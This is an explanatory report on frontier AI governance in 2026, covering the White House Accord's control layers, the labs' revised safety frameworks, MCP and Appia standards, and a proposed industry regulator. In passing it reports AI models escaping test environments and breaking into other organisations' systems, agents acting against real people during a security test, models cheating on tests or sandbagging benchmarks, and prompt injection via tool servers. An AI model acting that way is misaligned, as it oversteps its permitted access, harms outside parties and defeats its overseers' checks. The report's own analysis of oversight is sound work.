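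On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies sell frontier models to their cloud customers.

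The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Suppose a model in training gets onto the internet and copies files from another company's server:

1. The lab's own monitoring should catch the model doing it.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any fault.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the lab's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the lab deals with the problem.

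Incidents similar to this example have already happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents.

The Accord has no fines and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If a lab's board committee heard about the stolen files and decided a fix would take too long, the other signatories could complain, but the Accord gives them no way to punish the lab.

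Each company also picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. One lab could therefore pass an easy audit while another passed a hard one. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed legal standards and investors can sue them.

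None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The findings go to the board, whose members also answer to shareholders who may want the model on sale. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, and the duties in that text all concern checking for and fixing problems inside the company.

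The Accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one way. The 2023 signatories promised outside testing of their models, but nobody was assigned to check whether they kept their other promises. Under the Accord, someone from outside each company should at least look at its safety controls. The second layer may also be a real change for labs whose frameworks don't cover internal audits.

Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start. Critics of self-regulation could reasonably suspect that the pledge was partly meant to head off regulation, since it began in a conversation about regulation, though the text allows that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

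### The deadlines set in December

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. The White House published the results that evening in a statement on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
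| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review its compliance |

The White House worded some of these commitments more firmly than others. According to its statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" by the end of January. But each company only "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then, so a company that misses the date could still say it had tried.

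The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A lab that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met its deadline, even if the work takes another year. If the board committee meets in January, it may have to judge the lab's compliance before the auditor has found anything.

The roadmap is the easiest item to check, because the companies have agreed to announce it. They could show they had met the other deadlines by naming their auditors and publishing their minimum standards. A useful standard would be specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a company had broken it, such as a rule that monitoring must cover every training run and that a person must review serious alerts within a day. A standard that calls for "appropriate monitoring" would meet the deadline but give outsiders little to check.

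The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), and stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls. This is awkward because the Accord's six signatories are not the same companies as the Forum's six members. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but don't belong to the Forum, while Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but didn't sign. The Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't cover Nvidia or xAI, so either they will have to join or the Forum will need separate arrangements for them. The standards authority the labs are planning could eventually take over some of this work.

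Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines, and would be an obvious place to say which companies had met their deadlines.

### Escape clauses

A joint pledge usually leaves each lab to write the details into its own safety framework, which the lab can later rewrite. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. They recommend listing changes with reasons, which would let readers tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

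In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

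There is a sensible argument for such a clause. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 60%. Terrorists will probably use the rival's model. If OpenAI's safeguards also block many vaccine researchers, loosening them to stop 90% of attempts might help the researchers and add little danger.

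But the next lab can make the same argument by pointing to OpenAI's 90%, and a third can point to the second. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. Each step might look harmless compared with the worst model on the market. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

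A conditional promise can also encourage cooperation, as in the example of two labs with a model nearly ready, but only if the response hurts the lab that cut its testing short. When OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a careless rival has released a dangerous model, the rival may lose a few customers, but the public bears most of the added risk.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a promise to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safeguards. Version 3 no longer commits Anthropic to pausing regardless of what rivals do. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic said it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe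 was significant.

In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more, including regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals. By April the policy had reached version 3.1, which *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy, so Anthropic's score of 34% may no longer be accurate.

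Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. On this view, a careful lab that stops lets less careful ones take the lead, and then has less influence over how the technology develops. The same reasoning leads each lab in the two-lab example to ship early.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the extra disclosure but worried about "frog-boiling". Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold was supposed to trigger a definite response. With softer judgements, the danger could grow a little with each model without ever reaching a clear point at which the company had to stop.

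The critics have the stronger argument about the purpose of the pledge. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing, because that is when a lab is most tempted to continue, and Anthropic removed the pledge for that case. But a pledge that a company would break under pressure also does little good, and withdrawing it beforehand may have been more honest than abandoning it during a crisis.

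Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though its rivals had not agreed to do the same. Because it had dropped the promise, Anthropic could decide how long to pause, and it could have skipped the pause without breaking its policy.

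## Which technical standards do the labs share?

The leading labs share the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting their models to other software. They have no shared standard for showing customers that a model is safe, though several have started work on one.

Household electricity has standards for both compatibility and safety. The shape of a plug lets any kettle work in any socket. Because a kettle that fits can still be dangerous, a safety mark shows the buyer that somebody has tested it.

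### How an agent uses a tool

MCP is a common format for messages between an AI application and the tools it uses, such as databases and calendars. A tool's owner sets up an MCP server, a program that describes the tool's functions to AI applications and runs them on request.

Laura's claim for spoiled food, for example, depends on whether her power really went out. Suppose her insurer's agent can check this with the electricity company, which runs an MCP server for its records of power cuts:

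1. The insurer's software asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server sends back a list. One entry is "find_power_cuts", with a short description and the inputs it needs, a postcode and a date.
3. The software gives the list to the model, along with Laura's claim.
4. The model replies with the name of the tool and Laura's postcode and date. It can't contact the electricity company itself, so the software sends the request to the server.
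5. The server searches the records and reports a 20-hour power cut.
6. The software passes this result to the model, which carries on with the claim.

The message in step 4 looks like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_power_cuts",
    "arguments": { "postcode": "4000", "date": "2026-01-12" }
  }
}
```

The server's answer carries the same number, 7, so the software knows which request it belongs to.

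A common format saves programmers a lot of work. Connecting five AI applications to 40 tools individually would take 200 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 45. The insurer can also replace Claude with a GPT model without asking the electricity company to change anything.

Even with MCP, a server can pass on a prompt injection along with the records, so the insurer still has to decide which servers to trust and what its agent may do without asking a person.

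### Why Anthropic gave MCP away

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have since adopted it, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. Anthropic could afford to give MCP away because it charges for tokens rather than for connections to tools. The list of tools and the results they return count as input, so a customer whose agent uses more tools usually pays for more tokens.

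A connector that worked only with Claude would also have attracted fewer software companies, because ChatGPT had far more users. Anthropic made the format free for everyone, so other companies built connections that Anthropic would otherwise have had to build itself.

Rival labs had reason to adopt MCP because it let them use all the servers that already existed, instead of having to persuade thousands of developers to do the work again for a new format. There were more than 10,000 of these servers by December 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025).

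While Anthropic controlled MCP, it could have changed the format to suit Claude. In December 2025 it gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after software many companies share. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard way to give coding agents instructions about a project, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents. The Linux Foundation (2025) named eight top-tier members, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

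Companies help fund the Agentic AI Foundation, but technical committees decide how each project develops, according to Particle.news' *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation*. This makes it harder for a company to buy changes that suit its own products, though a large company can still gain influence by employing the engineers who do most of the work.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 more members in February and appointed David Nalley to chair its governing board. By August it also hosted A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other.

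Business customers gain bargaining power from an open connector because it lowers the cost of changing suppliers. Smaller developers may gain even more. Mistral, for example, can offer customers thousands of connections it could never have paid for. Anthropic and OpenAI get more usage but lose one way of keeping customers. This trade benefits whichever lab has the better model at the time.

### What a bank asks before it buys

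Suppose a bank wants an agent to read loan applications. A software company sells one that runs on an OpenAI model, and the bank sends the company a questionnaire.

| The bank's question | What the supplier could offer | What the bank still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent use our loan records? | Support for MCP | Whether it will handle them safely |
| Does your company manage AI risks properly? | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the model behaves |
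| How often does the model give harmful answers? | A grade on an MLCommons benchmark | Whether it reads loan applications correctly |
| Who has tested the parts of this product? | An assessment using Appia's specifications | How the parts work together at the bank |
| Will you tell us if something goes wrong? | A promise in the contract | Whether OpenAI will tell the supplier |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a company has to show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibility for it to particular people, assesses risks and fixes the problems it finds. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail, so two labs could both hold the certificate even if one's model cheated on 1% of tasks and the other's on half of them. A buyer would also need to check which products and departments the certificate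 covers.

The standard dates from December 2023, before labs were selling agents that could work for hours on their own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) reports that AI standards in general date from before general-purpose models, whereas fields such as aviation and medical devices have tried and tested standards for managing risk. Standards bodies also update the AI standards less regularly than labs update their safety frameworks. A lab's framework therefore fits its models better, but each lab writes its framework for its own use.

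MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, tests a model's responses to thousands of prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and weapons capable of mass harm. Other AI models evaluate the responses, and the tested model gets a grade from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

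A chatbot benchmark would be useful to a bank offering a chatbot to the public. It is less useful for assessing a system that processes loan applications, where the likely failures are misreading a salary or treating some applicants unfairly. It also doesn't show what an AI agent will do once it can change records.

### What Appia is meant to add

The Appia Foundation is supposed to make this sort of evidence easier to compare and reuse. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not among the 13.

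Appia plans to publish two layers of specifications. One explains what an AI system has to do to satisfy existing standards, and the other gives assessors the criteria and methods for checking whether it does. Appia says these specifications are not standards, although some may become standards later, according to *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving*.

The specifications come in modules, so each company has to assess only its own part of a product. For example, OpenAI might show that its model meets a module on resisting attacks. A software company that uses the model in an agent for a bank could give the bank that evidence, along with its own evidence on how the agent reads loan applications. If 50 software companies build on the same model, one assessment of the model could replace 50.

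OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that an assessment should disclose which system the assessors tested, what tools and resources it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. These details can change the result. For example, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, tests usually limit how much computing an agent can use, and raising the limit changes the measured ability. A bank that compared two models tested under different limits might therefore pick the wrong one.

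Safety evidence passed from a lab to its customers is less useful when the danger comes from combining the model with other software. A model might resist hidden instructions in a test, then follow them when a software company connects it to email. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. If an assessment takes six months, OpenAI may have replaced the model by the time a bank reads the result.

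Some of Appia's members would profit from more assessments. Nemko, for example, offers testing and certification, and Naaia sells compliance software. Another member, Armilla AI, says shared criteria would help insurers price AI risk. Insurers would have to do that before they could charge careless labs more.

### Guidance from governments

British and American agencies are working with the labs on voluntary practices that could become standards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and warns that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. A standard that applied only to finished products would miss those risks.

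The institute wants to develop best practice with the companies first and use it to inform formal standards later. This order makes sense because the methods are changing quickly and formal standards are slow to correct. The institute has also had to learn from its own mistakes, including a routine cybersecurity test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

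*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute can't legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. The institute therefore has little choice but to persuade, and a lab can praise an expensive practice without adopting it.

Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices apply when an AI agent, without instruction, undermines its operator's rules or safeguards. A lab that follows them watches for unexpected activity, shuts down the behaviour, confirms that it has contained the problem before letting agents resume work, and notifies the government. Members of a consortium led by one of the agencies, the National Institute of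 Standards and Technology, commented on the text. OpenAI takes part in that consortium.

In July 2026, a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A lab that sells worldwide would rather not repeat the same test for every government. If the institutes come to trust one another's results, a lab could give one institute longer access instead of giving ten a few days each.

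### What large customers want

Big corporate users of AI have started to organise too. Seven American companies launched the AI Deployer Council on 19 November 2026: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports their complaint that they have been left out of the debate on AI policy.

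John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that one of their worries is that labs have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. If OpenAI discovered that a model had been leaking data, a regulator might know before the bank whose customers were affected.

The other worry is that suddenly shutting down a model to deal with a safety problem may create new dangers for companies that rely on it in critical systems. Businesses experienced a limited version of this in the summer, when Anthropic withdrew Fable.

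The council's demands are about policy in general, but both complaints could lead to useful standards. One might set how soon a lab must warn its customers and what the warning must contain. Another might require labs to keep an older model available as a fallback. That would be better than making labs wait before a shutdown, because a delay would protect the customer's business while letting the faulty model continue to harm anyone it was harming.

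A standard that applied to every customer would benefit a small bank more than JPMorgan, because a small bank can't negotiate terms like these for itself and JPMorgan probably can.

### Do the leading firms write rules that suit themselves?

Standards written by the biggest companies can hurt smaller ones. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the labs setting them.

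Cost is one way a standard could favour the leaders. If each assessment costs $2 million, a developer that releases three models a year would pay $6 million. That is a tenth of annual revenue for a company that takes in $60 million, while Anthropic earned $6 million in less than an hour in the third quarter of 2026.

The criteria can also favour one way of doing business. If a standard required developers to monitor how people use their models, a company that publishes its weights couldn't comply, because it can't see what happens on other people's computers. The rule would help labs that keep their weights private, but it might still be justified, since nobody can cut off a criminal who has downloaded a model. Critics therefore need to show that a requirement does little for safety, not just that it inconveniences some developers.

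The usual reply is that the labs know their own models best. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* accepts that much of the technical expertise is inside the labs but says developers shouldn't set safety standards alone. That seems right. A committee without anyone from the labs might write tests that a dangerous model could easily pass.

MCP shows that a leading lab can write a standard that helps its rivals. But Anthropic gained from every company that adopted MCP, and a lab gains nothing when a smaller competitor passes a safety assessment. Appia's modules could lower costs for small software companies by letting them reuse a lab's evidence, but this would also give those companies a reason to build on a model from a lab that could afford the assessment.

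Appia's members include large buyers of AI, who have a reason to resist tests that add cost without giving them information. Appia also wants academics and governments to join so that it can set up an advisory board. The board may help less, because the companies can ignore its advice, so a vote on the criteria would protect smaller developers better.

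## Can the labs run their own regulator?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would write safety standards for frontier developers, including themselves. They can probably set it up without the government, but it would then have little power over a lab that broke its rules or refused to join. Self-regulation has worked better in finance and nuclear power, where a government agency can step in if the industry's own body fails.

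### The original proposal

The plan came from Demis Hassabis, who published it in July 2026 while running Google DeepMind. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that a commercial and geopolitical race was moving faster than researchers' understanding of AI. He wanted the United States to create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

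Suppose Google has a new Gemini model nearly ready to sell. Under the proposal:

1. The model takes a set of benchmark tests. If it scores above certain thresholds, it counts as a frontier model. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
2. Google gives the standards body access up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
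4. After release, Google works with the body to fix any critical flaws that turn up.

Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign models and those with published weights, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The labs would help write the first tests. Later the regulator would write its own and keep them secret. The industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and people the labs would also like to hire. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the regulator could also coordinate a slowdown.

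Hassabis expected companies to want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige. That may be true while the review is voluntary, but once a failed test can keep a product off the market, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to stay there, or to train its model to do badly on the benchmarks. The body would have to check for this.

The idea was popular within the industry. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised it. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body to open within months, ideally before the end of the year.

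### How the public body became a private one

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been discussing the idea since July, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. They originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the effort, according to 李 in the Chinese financial news site article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

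The White House told the three labs to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. That gave Zuckerberg and Huang something close to a veto. Both later signed the White House Accord, which has no regulator.

The labs went ahead anyway. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Altman told employees they would have to create the body without relying on the government to lead. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), promised to work on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and said they would complement mandatory rules, not replace them.

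On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would have four jobs:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
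- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the labs' voluntary commitments mean in practice
- decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs.

The third job could be especially useful, because a shared definition of intolerable risk would let outsiders tell when a lab had broken its promise to stop at that level.

The working group hasn't agreed on whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If SAFA did its own testing, it would handle unreleased models from competing companies and have to keep each company's staff away from the others' secrets.

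The group has considered well-known people from both American political parties. Candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was on a shortlist for chair. As of September the group had not approached everyone on its lists, according to 李.

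Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates the labs' models and might need SAFA to approve it as an auditor.

As of 5 December, the companies had not announced SAFA's opening, leader or budget. They were aiming to open it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, so it isn't late yet. But the Accord's signatories are already coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, and their 31 December deadline for hiring auditors will probably come before SAFA has decided which auditors are qualified.

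### What makes FINRA a regulator

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and monitors the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Although FINRA is private, American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

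Suppose a brokerage firm pushes retired customers into risky investments because those investments pay it a higher commission. FINRA can demand the firm's records, hold a hearing, and fine or expel it. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a court. If the expulsion stands, the firm can no longer legally work as a broker for the public. If the law didn't require membership, the firm could carry on as before without paying the membership fee.

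The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules. It publishes each proposal so that others can object, which makes it harder for large brokers to write a rule that mainly hurts small ones.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to take part? | Yes, by law | Not at first, but later to sell in the US | No |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody |
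| Who writes the rules? | FINRA, with SEC approval | The body, consulting the labs at first | SAFA |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Who inspects or tests? | FINRA | The body, with federal agencies | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA |
| What happens to a company that fails? | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, it can't release the model in the US | Not announced |

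In the later stage of Hassabis's proposal, the AI body would be as powerful as FINRA, but this would almost certainly require a new law. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Fortune also cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would supervise the new body. The SEC knows a lot about financial fraud but very little about viruses or AI agents, so it would have to hire experts.

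Fines alone might not deter labs much. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, which was FINRA's largest penalty at the time. Anthropic took in that much every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier example of two labs with a model nearly ready, testing was the better choice for both only if the penalty was above $2 billion. A lab that had joined SAFA voluntarily could also leave instead of paying.

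Customers could make leaving expensive. If large banks bought only from SAFA members, a lab that left or was expelled would lose a lot of business, even without a law. But the banks would have to agree that membership meant something, and an industry body that can shut a competitor out of the market raises antitrust questions.

FINRA also has gaps in its oversight. Its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed the huge fraud he ran through an investment-advice business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business and missed the fraud too.

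An AI regulator could have a similar blind spot if it reviewed only models about to go on sale. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal safety test, and a review in the month before release may come too late to prevent an accident like that.

### What happened in other industries

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects and rates each plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare.

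A bad rating also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO.

Peer pressure had limits, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much improvement. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh letter about the management, and the company's top executives left. American reactors became much more reliable over this period, but the government also tightened its supervision, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

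The chemical industry's programme was weaker. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care a few years later. Members had to adopt codes on pollution and safety, but during the first decade no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and they faced no real penalty for ignoring them.

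King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants in a study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, allowing for differences in size and type of business. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted more for their type of business were more likely to join. This suggests that a company could improve its reputation by joining without doing much else. It doesn't prove that the programme made anyone pollute more, since the companies that joined may have found pollution harder to cut.

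Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that taking part made accidents at a plant less likely. Members apparently took the codes more seriously when following them also saved money, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment while pollution mostly hurts the neighbours. AI labs may likewise take more care to follow a shared standard that stops agents from misleading customers than one that protects people who don't buy from them.

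| | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders inspect members? | Yes, including staff from other plants | No | Sometimes |
| Does a bad result cost money? | Yes, through insurance | No | Not yet |
| Can customers easily switch to a rival? | Rarely, when INPO began | Often | Often |
| Can a government close a dangerous operation? | Yes | Sometimes, under other laws | No US agency has a clear power to do so |

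Inspection is the easiest condition for AI labs to meet. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both backed giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, according to Hindustan Times. Frontier AI also has few developers, so any that are missing from an agreement are easy to notice.

The lack of competition between nuclear companies is harder to copy. Most of them were local monopolies in 1979, so they didn't lose customers by teaching another company how to run its reactor safely. They also knew that one more meltdown could turn the public against every reactor in the country. A disaster at one AI lab could bring strict laws for all of them, but after a smaller accident, the lab's customers might just switch to a competitor.

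Nuclear inspectors also had a good idea of what a well-run plant looked like. AI researchers can measure whether a model cheats on a particular test, but they can't yet reliably predict what it will do in untested situations. SAFA would have to develop its methods while using them to judge its own members.

### Who would write the tests?

Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the big American labs a "cartel" and wants the public and governments to lead, in consultation with the industry.

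Gomez has a commercial interest in this, since Cohere sells to customers who would rather not depend on an American lab. Hassabis's proposal would also exempt any Cohere model below the frontier, but the exemption may not help much if customers start asking every supplier for SAFA's approval. Cohere would then have to pay for an assessment designed around much larger companies or explain why it didn't have one.

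David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes a related objection to Amodei's proposals for a law. He calls them "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Exempting weaker models would solve much of this problem if SAFA set the threshold fairly.

The founders control the threshold. According to 李, SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, and Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round. They could later come under rules they hadn't helped write. Hassabis proposed board seats for open-source representatives, but the three companies haven't said whether SAFA will have any.

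Even honest founders would be tempted to favour tests that suited their own models. In Gray Swan's results, an OpenAI model cheated least and a Google model was best at resisting hidden instructions. If SAFA had to decide which of these mattered more, each company would have a reason to prefer the test its own model did best on. A board with a majority of independent members would help, and so would publishing the tests once they were no longer in use.

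SAFA could also give politicians an excuse to postpone a law. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's recent conduct is some evidence against this suspicion, since Lehane called for mandatory federal rules and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. But OpenAI can't control whether Congress uses SAFA as an excuse for delay.

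Speed is a good argument for SAFA. International standards bodies can take years to agree on a text, while Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every three months. The labs' expertise is a weaker argument, since a regulator could consult the labs without giving them the final say.

Supporters can also point out that Congress hasn't passed a law. Some states have, however. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes how California's law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. (One of the report's contributors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, so finding independent experts is a problem for governments too.)

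A federal regulator could go further. Under a plan from ARI, an AI policy group, it would set minimum safety standards using evidence from companies, government analysts and independent researchers. It could raise the standards but never lower them.

SAFA would still be worth having in the meantime, because it could agree on definitions and try out tests that a regulator might later adopt. But it can't make an unwilling company take part, and Amodei himself wrote that only a law could ensure that every developer complied.

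### Competing verifiers with a government licence

Another option is for the government to license several private organisations to check AI developers. The government would decide what the checks had to achieve, such as making sure that a model couldn't help a beginner build a biological weapon. Each organisation would design its own tests and sell its services to developers. The government would supervise the organisations and revoke the licence of any that did bad work.

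This arrangement could keep some of the speed of self-regulation without giving three large labs control of a single body. Verifiers could compete to find cheaper or more accurate tests, and one might specialise in models with published weights. In a voluntary version, a developer could join a verifier's programme or stay under the ordinary law. Some versions would attract developers by protecting them from certain lawsuits.

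California has moved in this direction. By 9 September, its legislature had passed two bills that OpenAI endorsed. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. In November, the founder of a company that sells AI certification described both bills as part of the official response to the summer's accidents (Nairametrics, *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI*, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the governor signed them.

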